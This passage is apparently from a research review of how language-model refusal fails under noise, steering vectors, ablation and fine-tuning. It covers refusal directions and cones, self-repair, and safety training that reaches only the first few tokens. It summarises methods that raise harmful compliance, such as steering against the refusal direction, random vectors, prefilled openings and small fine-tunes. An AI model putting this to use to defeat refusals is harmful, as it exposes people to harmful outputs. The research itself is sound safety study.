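When an erasing neuron relaxes, nothing has taken over the lost function. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already present in the intact model. They had four chat models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, they varied it by degrees and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution was close to a straight line:

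contribution = b + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The constants b and γ are specific to each direction. In 52 of the 68 directions, γ was negative, which means the direction counteracts the signal. With b = 0.5 and γ = −1, for example, the direction would subtract 0.5 from the verdict in the intact model and add 0.5 once the signal was gone. An experimenter who only deleted the signal would see what looked like a helper switching on, although the direction had followed the same rule throughout. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in these tests, so its share seems to depend on the task and the kind of damage.

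Other work describes components that look more like spares. The standard example is GPT-2 small completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the name changed Mary's lead over John by only 0.28 logits, from an original 2.57. Removing those three together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone. Redundancy predicts this, because each group can compensate for the other's loss only if it is still present. But Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit, and all seven that followed their rule were counterweights, so it is unclear how many of the backups are really spares.

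Either arrangement steadies the output. Counterweights may be more relevant to noise, since they respond to a signal that is too strong or too weak, while a spare helps only after a loss.

Repair also occurs after damage milder than deletion. Using the same name task, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) coarsely rounded the weights of ten attention heads in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

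Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models and found that the larger ones repaired less damage. They removed enough heads from each model to cause a loss of 0.5 logits if the rest of the network did not respond. The smallest model made up the whole loss, while in the largest, with 12 billion weights, about 0.38 logits of the loss remained. Some heads normally suppress the name the model is about to predict, and easing that suppression offsets part of the damage. The suppression equaled 25% of the name's final lead in the smallest model but only 5% in the largest, so the smallest had more to ease. This result covers only one skill, but it counts against the assumption that larger models have more backup for everything. If other skills follow the same pattern, the redundancy explanation predicts a smaller gap between refusal and competence in larger models. The noise experiments include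 too few competence scores to test that prediction.

### Plateaus around normal activations

Experiments that shift activations are a closer match to noise than experiments that remove components. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts and recorded the last token's activation after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the model on blends of the two,

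A + t(B − A)

with t going from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved. For unrelated prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply over a short interval, then levelled off. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Other researchers call the flat area around a single activation an activation plateau. When the two prompts were nearly the same, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a fairly even rate, which suggests that both activations lay in one region.

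In models with random weights, the output changed steadily as t increased, without plateaus. The jump became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families, though Gemma was an exception. Models therefore learn to tolerate small disturbances, and larger models tend to learn this better.

Plateaus should protect refusal too. A request the model refuses and one it answers need different opening words, so their activations probably lie in different stable regions. Noise would then have no effect until it pushed the activation over the boundary, and then a large effect. This resembles the steep fall in refusals that Gao and colleagues found as they moved activations further from their starting points. Crossing the boundary could also explain why the answers are fluent, if the activation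 ends up in a neighbouring region where the model answers normally.

However, noise doesn't reliably move an activation into another stable region. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that plateaus were much flatter around activations the model had produced than around random points with the same mean and covariance. An activation that noise has pushed far from its usual position may therefore be less protected against further disturbance.

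The same experiments give a rough width for the plateaus. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved an early activation in GPT-2 small towards a random point, the output changed fastest after about 26 units on average, compared with about 21 when they moved it towards another real activation. A typical activation was about 56 units long, so the plateau ended before the shift reached half the activation's length. Gu and colleagues added noise as long as the activation itself. Newer models may have wider plateaus, but plateaus of this width are too narrow to explain competence under noise that strong.

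### Which disturbances the network corrects

Plateaus may exist because models appear to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. The directions for different concepts then overlap slightly, and each active concept adds a little interference to the others. A network that computes with such concepts has to suppress the interference while letting real signals through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether language models do this. They rotated an activation h towards a chosen direction d:

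h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · |h| · d

Here |h| is the length of h, and d has length 1 and is perpendicular to h. The rotation preserves the activation's length, so a change in length cannot cause the effect. They rotated the activation at an early layer and recorded the angle at which the change in the activation near the end of the network exceeded a threshold.

The experiment compared single directions with mixtures of two. The directions likely to represent concepts were differences of means between paired sentences (for example, one about "he" and one about "she"), features from a sparse autoencoder, and directions found by searching for a large effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, the main directions of variation in normal activations, and differences between randomly paired texts.

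If only the size of a change mattered, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions would break the plateau at the same angle as either one alone. The controls behaved this way. Mixtures of the likely concept directions broke the plateau at a larger angle, so the network damped them more than the pure directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the difference with an exponent p, which is 2 when only size matters. The median p was 2.30 for differences of means, 2.19 for autoencoder features and 2.16 for directions from the search, and between 1.97 and 2.02 for the controls. The result for differences of means held in six models from different families.

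The effect is small for two directions. According to the formula, an even mixture of n equally sensitive directions needs a rotation whose sine is n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for one direction alone. With n = 2 and p = 2.3, the sine is about 5% larger. If the formula also holds for larger mixtures, the sine for a mixture of 100 concepts would be 35% larger. Random noise resembles such a mixture, so this correction could noticeably weaken the noise. The true effect may be stronger, because researchers can only approximate the directions. In a toy network whose concepts were known exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the test directions moved away from the true ones.

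None of this suggests that the correction protects competence more than refusal. A refusal direction is a difference of means, the kind of signal that the correction appears to preserve. The finding also suggests that autoencoder features should disturb a model more than random vectors of the same length, yet Korznikov and colleagues found that the two weakened refusal about equally. The vectors they added may have been so long that both kinds pushed the model well past the plateau.

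Another form of correction happens all the time. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families tend to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The pattern developed during pretraining rather than later tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, layers counteracted small changes along about 3,000 of 4,096 directions. Amplifying a layer's output made the next layer counteract it more strongly, but this response began to weaken once the output exceeded twice its normal size. Patrawala and colleagues note that effective steering can use up to ten times a feature's highest observed value, perhaps because it has to overcome this correction.

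Correction is thus strongest for small disturbances, and many steering experiments use large ones. For example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated an activation in Gemma 2 9B by 30 degrees towards a vector for poverty, and the model continued a neutral sentence with a passage about a person too poor to buy food. (Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation would rotate it by 45 degrees.) The vector clearly changed the subject, but the passage was still fluent. Fluency in such cases doesn't require the network to cancel the disturbance, since many continuations are acceptable.

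### Deleting and swapping whole layers

The most drastic experiments remove whole layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring ones, without retraining, in models from five families with up to 6.9 billion weights. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Damage to the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers also broke some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier reported that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

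Lad and colleagues propose that language models compute in four stages. The first layers combine tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features of the meaning. From about the middle of the network, many neurons jointly promote likely next words, and the last layers suppress unlikely ones. The middle layers would then be robust because their neurons' contributions overlap, as the redundancy explanation requires.

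Another possibility is that a deleted layer contributed little. A layer-pruning study described by the AI company Zyphra suggests that pretraining may make poor use of the deeper layers. Deleting one layer at a time can't distinguish an unused layer from one with a backup, but deleting pairs could. Losing a layer and its backup together should do more damage than the two separate losses combined, as it did with the heads in GPT-2 small.

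Deleting one middle layer is also a milder disturbance than adding noise with the same norm as the activation. The deletion removes one term from the residual stream and leaves the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers in place, while the noise disturbs the whole sum. A model that keeps 95% of its original accuracy may still do worse on long calculations, because small losses on each token can add up. Lad and colleagues measured next-token predictions and a few standard tests, but not refusal. Deleting each layer of a chat model in turn and scoring both refusal and competence would show whether refusal fails first.

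### Why repair might not protect refusal

If self-repair works on any signal, it should protect refusal too, and there are signs that it does to some extent. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer so that later layers could not restore it. This makes their results hard to compare with those of McGrath and colleagues, who removed one layer's output and left the later layers able to compensate. Liu and colleagues found that warnings replaced stock refusals, which also suggests that the decision not to comply has some backup, even if its usual wording has little.

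Repair can also work against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examined attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models. Removing a small share of them made the models safer. The paper lists self-repair as one reason why removal alone has limited benefits, which would mean that the network restores its tendency to comply.

A supporter of the redundancy explanation could answer that refusal is learned too late in training to benefit fully. Patrawala and colleagues found that correction between layers develops in pretraining, and Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweight response in base models as in their chat versions, so much of the machinery exists before safety training starts. But later training can add to it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model to supply the right name and found that self-repair for one of the heads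 involved grew during training. This is an early result for one head, in a skill that already had backups, so it shows that late training can strengthen repair but not that it can create repair where there was none.

A better explanation is that repair may restore fluent, relevant text without restoring refusal. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer acts to reduce the error in the next-token prediction carried by the current activation. If one head fails to supply a name, a name is still the likely continuation, and a later head can provide it. When refusal fails, however, an answer to the user's question is also a natural continuation, and pretraining did little to train later layers to turn it into a refusal. Rushing and Nanda present their idea as speculative, and extending it to refusal is more speculative still. They also mention that some heads with basic functions, such as attending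 to the previous token, don't seem to benefit from repair, so some parts of competence also seem to lack backup.

No published study seems to have measured self-repair for both refusal and a capability in the same model, though the methods exist. Researchers could choose two groups of attention heads with equal logit contributions, one supporting a refusing opening and the other a correct fact. They could then remove each group and compare how much of the lost contribution the network restores. If it restored 70% for the fact and 20% for the refusal, the redundancy explanation would have its first direct support. Similar shares would mean that competence is durable for some other reason, such as wider margins. Researchers would also need to count how often the model complied, since a weaker refusing opening may only change the wording of a refusal.

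## Must a perturbation touch the refusal direction to stop refusal?

The small-mechanism and coverage explanations differ on which perturbations should stop refusal. If refusal depends on a small mechanism, a perturbation should stop it only by weakening the signal along the refusal direction, or along one of a few such directions. If safety training covers too few kinds of input, a shift in any direction should stop refusal if it moves an activation far enough from familiar ones. The redundancy explanation fits either result because it mainly concerns competence.

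Steering vectors that researchers made for other purposes allow a test, because some of them overlap with the refusal direction and others don't.

### Vectors for traits unrelated to refusal

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* provides the best evidence that overlap with the refusal direction matters. The researchers steered six chat models with vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They made each vector from multiple-choice questions by averaging the difference in activation between the answer that shows the trait and the answer that doesn't.

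On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the harmful-compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points, so Qwen 14B's rise from 4% to 42% was unusually large. With simple templates designed to weaken refusal, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made the models refuse more.

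Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. The experimenters measured it by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They then tested how well this number predicted the change in harmful compliance per unit of steering strength. The table shows the result for one template, along with the average reduction in steering's effect on compliance when they removed the overlap from the vectors:

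| Model | Variation between vectors explained by similarity | Reduction in effect after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88% | 19% |

In every model except the smallest, vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised compliance and vectors that pointed along it lowered compliance. A 0.1 decrease in similarity to the refusal direction was associated with about 19 more points of compliance per unit of steering strength in Qwen 32B, but fewer than four in Llama 2 7B. The experimenters conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this similarity, but the vectors differed in length, so longer vectors in the larger models could account for some of the difference.

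These correlations come from the template with the clearest pattern, and the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. The traits were also the same in each model, so the five strong correlations are not independent confirmations, although they are still too strong to be chance.

The same overlap predicted wrongful refusals of harmless requests. Steering Qwen models more strongly towards self-awareness, which points against the refusal direction, made them refuse fewer of these requests. Steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, made them refuse many more. This second overlap may arise because the refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones and so partly represents hostile content.

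### Removing the overlap

Vectors kept most of their average effect on compliance after experimenters removed their overlap with the refusal direction. The experimenters subtracted each vector's component along that direction before adding the vector to the activations. For Qwen 14B under one template, the average change in compliance, whether up or down, fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Across the six models, the average reduction was between 11% and 25%.

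Similarity explains about 90% of the variation between vectors, yet removing the overlap reduces the effect by only a fifth. These results can both hold if the overlap is correlated with another component that affects refusal. Suppose that refusal depends equally on two directions, r and s, and that researchers have measured only r. If each vector has a component of x along r and 4x along s, where x varies between vectors, its total effect is 5x. The overlap with r then predicts the effect perfectly, but removing it leaves 4x, or 80% of the effect.

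The paper similarly suggests that refusal occupies more dimensions than the one the experimenters measured. It also suggests that later layers may turn what is left of the vector into a component along the refusal direction. If so, the vector weakens the refusal signal only after further processing, and its similarity to the refusal direction at the layer where it enters would not show this.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to find the part of a vector that does the damage. Instead of using the standard refusal direction, they trained a direction for each vector. Removing it had to restore refusal of harmful requests, preserve the trait the vector was meant to produce, and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows average harmful compliance over three traits and seven kinds of test, six of which used methods designed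 to defeat refusal:

| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed from vector | Trained direction removed from vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13% of the increase in compliance in Qwen 7B, 45% in Qwen 14B and 15% in Llama. Removing the trained direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the two Qwen models. The intended traits kept between 88% and 113% of their strength on average. Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four and eight directions from one vector. Removing two lowered compliance slightly further but weakened the intended trait by more than half, and removing four or eight did no better than removing one.

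They conclude that the damage comes from a separable part of the vector. Their results fit this, but the method could also succeed with a vector that had no such part. Removing a component means adding its opposite, which can itself promote refusal. For example, let v = (1, 0), where the first number is the trait and the second is refusal, so v has no effect on refusal. Removing the component of v along b = (0.28, −0.96) gives roughly (0.92, 0.27), which keeps 92% of the trait but pushes towards refusal. Compliance in the Qwen models fell below its level without steering, which suggests that something like this happened, at least in part.

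If a vector weakens refusal by pointing against the refusal direction, the reversed vector should strengthen refusal. This was broadly true of the Qwen models. In Llama, steering either way weakened refusal in several tests, by 30 points in one direction and 24 in the other in the most symmetrical case. This looks like general disruption, but each figure averages three traits whose vectors may point in different ways. Llama's compliance was already so low that it could hardly fall, so one trait could have raised average compliance in one direction and another trait in the other. On plain requests, only one direction raised Llama's compliance.

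### A vector for output format

*Steering Externalities* tested two vectors that a developer might use to make a model more helpful. The first, which reduces refusals of harmless requests, raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. This is a poor test of whether a perturbation must overlap with the refusal direction, because the experimenters made the vector by reversing one that separates refusing from complying.

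The second vector makes a model answer in JSON, a format for structured data. The experimenters found it by comparing activations for the same requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of valid JSON outputs on ordinary tasks from 61% to 74%, and compliance with harmful requests from zero to 11.5%. A later version of the paper reports that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also weakened refusal.

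According to the paper, a model refuses when a score w·h exceeds a threshold, where h is the activation and w is a direction that detects harm. Adding αv changes the score by α(w·v), so a vector with a negative w·v could lower the score below the threshold. As evidence, the experimenters used t-SNE to map the activations in two dimensions and drew a line that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The JSON vector moved 58% of harmful requests to the harmless side, and the compliance vector moved 61%. These percentages are only a rough indication, because t-SNE distorts distances and can misrepresent how groups relate.

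The JSON vector may also stop refusal by making its usual openings less likely, which would not require touching the refusal direction. A JSON answer usually begins with a bracket, and making a bracket more likely makes an apology less likely, even if the model still represents the request as harmful and the refusal signal is intact.

### The argument from random vectors

The evidence that a perturbation can stop refusal without touching the refusal direction comes from vectors that were not designed to target refusal. Korznikov and colleagues found that the features that weakened refusal had almost no similarity to a known refusal direction. They also found that a vector that worked on one harmful request often failed on another. If it had simply turned off a general refusal mechanism, it should have worked on most of them.

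In Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors stopped refusal for at least five requests. The model has 4,096 numbers per activation, so a random vector's cosine similarity to any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/64, and only about one vector in 700 has a similarity above 0.05 or below -0.05. Close alignment with one direction therefore cannot be the cause. Allowing for several refusal directions hardly changes this, because on average only 5/4,096 of a random vector's squared length, or 0.12%, lies in any given set of five perpendicular directions.

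This argument is weaker than it looks, because a long vector can disturb the refusal signal without aligning closely with the refusal direction. If the signal is again a tenth as long as the activation, a random vector three-quarters as long as the activation typically raises or lowers the signal by about 12%. If refusals failed whenever the signal dropped by 20%, chance overlap alone would stop about 4.4% of them, close to the rate that Korznikov and colleagues found. The successful vectors would have an average similarity of only about −0.03 to the refusal direction. The length of the refusal signal is an assumption here, but the example shows that a near-zero similarity does not rule out an effect through the refusal direction. A better test would check whether the vectors that stop refusal have a slightly negative average similarity to that direction, which a sample of 1,000 vectors is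 large enough to detect.

### How a perpendicular vector could weaken refusal

Normalisation lets even a perpendicular vector weaken the refusal signal, and the effect grows with the vector's length. A vector c times as long as the activation reduces every existing component to 1/√(1 + c²) of its strength:

| Length of added vector, relative to the activation | What remains of every existing component |
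|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 80% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 45% |

This calculation shows how a perturbation could stop refusal without targeting it, though it is only an illustration because real layers also respond to the added vector itself. If a model refuses only when the refusal signal is at least half its normal strength, adding any perpendicular vector twice as long as the activation stops refusal, because it leaves the signal at 1/√5, or about 45%, of that strength.

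Other abilities could survive the same weakening if they depend on comparisons. If the model is choosing between two words with scores of 3 and 2, shrinking both to 45% gives 1.35 and 0.9, so the first word still scores higher. A behaviour that depends on a fixed threshold is more fragile than one that depends on which of several signals is largest. But it is unclear whether refusal has a fixed threshold. If the model instead compares a signal for refusing with a signal for answering, and both shrink equally, refusal should also survive.

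Shrinking also cannot explain why vectors differ, because all perpendicular vectors of the same length weaken the refusal signal equally and should stop the same refusals. If chance overlap with the refusal direction were the explanation, a stronger vector would unlock every request that a weaker one does, as with a uniform shift in the margin, but this rarely happens. These differences between vectors are the strongest part of Korznikov and colleagues' argument, and they count against both mechanisms as complete explanations.

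A vector could have different effects on different requests if it disturbed the steps that produce the refusal signal. Suppose two neurons each detect a different kind of harmful request, and each adds x − 1 to the refusal signal when its input x exceeds 1. A request of either kind gives the matching neuron an input of 3, which produces a signal of 2. If a vector lowers the first neuron's input by 2.5 and leaves the second's unchanged, the signal for the first kind of request falls to zero, while the signal for the second stays at 2. The vector then stops only the first kind of refusal, although it may have no component along the refusal direction where it is added. This explanation would also fit the weaker effect of random vectors in late layers.

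Removing one direction can affect a perpendicular one in later layers. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found a second direction that controls refusal and is exactly perpendicular to the standard one. Removing either direction at a single layer leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but when the researchers removed either one throughout the network, the other became weaker in later layers.

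Vectors with low similarity can also work by the same mechanism. Cheng and colleagues used three methods to make refusal vectors for the same layer of two small models, and the similarities between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. They identified the connections between attention and MLP components that carried each vector's effect to the output. For each vector, a set of about a tenth of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect, and the sets for different vectors overlapped by about 90% or more. One vector's set also worked for the others, while a random set twice as large reproduced less than a tenth of the effect.

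All three vectors were designed to control refusal, so the result doesn't show that random vectors use the same connections. The method could test whether they do. When Cheng and colleagues kept every attention score at its unsteered value, steering lost only about 9% of its effect, so their vectors hardly depend on changing which tokens the model attends to. If random vectors lost most of their effect under the same restriction, they would be stopping refusal in a different way.

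### Is there only one refusal direction?

So far the question has assumed that refusal has one direction to touch. Wollschläger and colleagues argue that it has many. They used an optimisation method to search for directions that induce refusal when added and stop it when removed, with little effect on harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

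λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions and none of the λ values is negative. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

Many directions in a cone could still affect the same mechanism, so Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for directions that are more strictly independent. Two directions meet their definition if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several that nearly met this condition. Each worked less well than the standard direction, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better.

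An optimiser searching thousands of dimensions may find directions that change a model's behaviour but that the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues checked one of the independent directions and found that changes to the input text could weaken it, which suggests it isn't only an artefact of the search. But they trained all the directions to reproduce the same example answers, which they had made with the standard direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

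*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It tests one, two, three or five directions extracted from activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. One direction was enough to induce or stop refusals that come from safety training, and adding more helped little.

The two findings are compatible, because the second paper also found that several different directions can each control refusal on their own. Suppose three independent signals each contribute 1 and the model refuses when their total exceeds 2.5. Removing any one stops refusal, so an experimenter who found only one would conclude that refusal has a single direction, even though three contribute to it. Refusal that works this way would also be easier to break than refusal with backups, since disturbing any of the three signals would be enough.

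Refusals behaved differently when the same experimenters told the models to refuse everything, including harmless requests. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. Removing those directions had little effect in Llama and damaged coherence in Qwen. Removing the directions for safety refusals also did little to stop the models from following the instruction to refuse.

By contrast, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that refusing a harmful request has much in common with refusing a question the model can't answer. It compared 213 sets of prompts matched for topic and wording. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge, but one trained on refusals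 for lack of knowledge was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. The shared direction may represent refusal in general, with other directions representing the reason. Following an explicit instruction to refuse seems to depend on something else.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A perturbation could also prevent refusal by stopping the model from recognising that a request is harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues used steering to test whether recognising harm and refusing are separate. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful. Models refused when steered along the refusal direction, but their judgement of whether the request was harmful tended not to change, and a model could refuse a request that it represented as harmless.

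*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found a similar separation between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B. Harmful and harmless requests averaged about five standard deviations apart along the harm direction, but its similarity to the refusal direction was only 0.16. *HARC* (2026) also describes the two as separable and proposes training that ties them together.

If recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, noise that disrupts recognition should weaken the refusal signal in later layers. Noise could also break the connection between the two steps, so that the model represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway. Comparing the harmfulness and refusal signals before and after a perturbation should show which happened.

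Such measurements need care because researchers usually read the harm direction at the last token of the request. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, which token came last explained the readings along this direction. If most harmful requests in a dataset end in one punctuation mark and most harmless ones end in another, the resulting "harm direction" could therefore partly detect punctuation. Some consistent signal remained when the experimenters compared only requests with the same last token. The causal results of Zhao and colleagues are also harder to explain by punctuation, since a direction that detected only punctuation should not change a model's judgement of harm.

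### Models that reason before they answer

In a reasoning model, some of what determines refusal is in the text the model has already written. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied an 8-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained to reason. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses, and varied both the steering and the chain of thought:

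| Steering against refusal | Chain of thought | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written again during steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

The original chain of thought helped the model refuse despite the steering, since compliance was much higher when the experimenters left that reasoning out. Reasoning written under steering raised compliance to 48% even after the steering stopped. If the effects of the steering (39%) and the altered reasoning (48%) were independent, combining them would have produced about 68% compliance. The observed rate was 94%, which suggests that each makes the other more effective.

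A perturbation can therefore stop refusal in this model in two ways: by changing the activations while the model writes its answer, or by changing the reasoning that the model later reads. Changed reasoning can still affect the answer after the perturbation ends. A vector might therefore stop refusal without weakening the refusal signal while the model answers, if it had earlier steered the reasoning away from the harm in the request.

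Yang and colleagues tested only one model and did not establish which parts of the reasoning affect the answer. In a check of 50 answers, the classifier they used for scoring also mislabelled 16% of refusals as compliance, so the lower compliance rates may be somewhat too high. The differences between conditions are probably too large for this error to explain.

### An experiment to settle the question

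On current evidence, adding a vector that points against the refusal direction stops refusal effectively, but a vector can also do so without overlapping with that direction at the layer where it is added. It is not yet known whether a vector without this overlap still works by weakening the refusal signal in later layers.

Researchers could test this by adding random vectors to a chat model's internal states, at a strength that changes few of its answers on ordinary tests. For each request, they would first run the model without the vector and record the component along the refusal direction at every layer after the point where the vector will be added. They would then add the vector and, at each of those layers, reset the component to its recorded value while leaving everything else perturbed. They would do this only up to the first token of the answer, because after that the texts may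 differ and the recorded values no longer apply.

Suppose random vectors stop 50 of 1,000 refusals. If resetting the component along the refusal direction restores 45 of them, the vectors work through that direction even though they don't initially overlap with it. If it restores only five, refusal fails in some other way, and the researchers should repeat the test with all the directions of a refusal cone. Resetting a random direction would provide one control, and running the procedure on harmless requests, which the model should still answer, would provide another.

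If even the whole cone failed to restore refusal, that would be strong evidence against a small switch. It would fit the coverage explanation, in which later layers do not respond properly to a normal refusal signal when the rest of the activation is unfamiliar. Success would be harder to interpret, because poor coverage could also prevent the refusal signal from forming. Researchers would then need to compare how much the perturbation weakened different signals. If the refusal signal lost half its strength while signals for the request's topic and language lost a fifth, refusal would have a specific weakness. If all of them lost a fifth, refusal would fail first only because it had the smallest margin.

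## What fine-tuning removes and what it leaves

Noise, steering and ablation all give a model activations that its own weights would not have produced. Fine-tuning changes the weights instead, and the model then runs on the activations those weights produce. If it answers a plainly typed harmful request that it used to refuse, the cause can't be an unfamiliar input format or a vector added from outside. The coverage explanation can then hold only in a weaker form, in which the new weights turn a familiar request into activations slightly different from those on which the model learned to refuse.

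Fine-tuning is also a less even test of competence and refusal than noise is. Noise disturbs every ability alike, while fine-tuning on good answers to harmless requests gives the model practice in answering but none in refusing. If the fine-tuned model stays competent but refuses less, the reason may be that it practised only answering.

### Refusal after a little further training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that very little fine-tuning on harmful examples removed most refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers had a smaller effect. After one pass through this data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 31.8% of 330 harmful requests, up from 5.5%, and Llama 2 did so for 16.1%, up from 0.3%.

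Fine-tuning weakened some refusals more than others. Requests about fraud and deception were consistently among those that lost the most protection, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Random vectors also made Llama 3.1 8B comply most often in this category. One would expect two such different disturbances to strongly affect the same category if its refusals were easier to overturn.

### Safety training mostly changes the opening

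Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which may explain these losses. On the same 330 requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

A base model will usually behave safely if its answer starts with the opening words of a refusal. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without such an opening, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma 7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could succeed by making the opening more probable and changing almost nothing else.

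To find out whether it did, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions one token at a time. They paired each request with a harmful answer that another model had written. At each position, they gave both models the request and the answer up to that point, and compared their probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = sum over tokens i of P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i))

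where P is the chat model's distribution and Q the base model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose the chat model gives a refusing word a probability of 99% and a complying word 1%, while the base model gives them 30% and 70%. The divergence is about 1.14. If two words further on have probabilities of 72% and 28% in one model and 70% and 30% in the other, it is about 0.001.

In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Consistent with this, the chat models often continued a harmful answer once it had started.

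Part of the pattern may be unrelated to safety. The next word is more constrained when more text precedes it, so two related models should agree more at later positions whatever the subject. Repeating the measurement on harmless answers would show how much of the difference is specific to refusal.

There is still good reason to expect shallow training. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that training would need to penalise. In the extreme case, the model gives a harmful first token probability 0 but continues the harmful answer with probability 1 if that token appears anyway. The whole answer has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so training has nothing left to correct.

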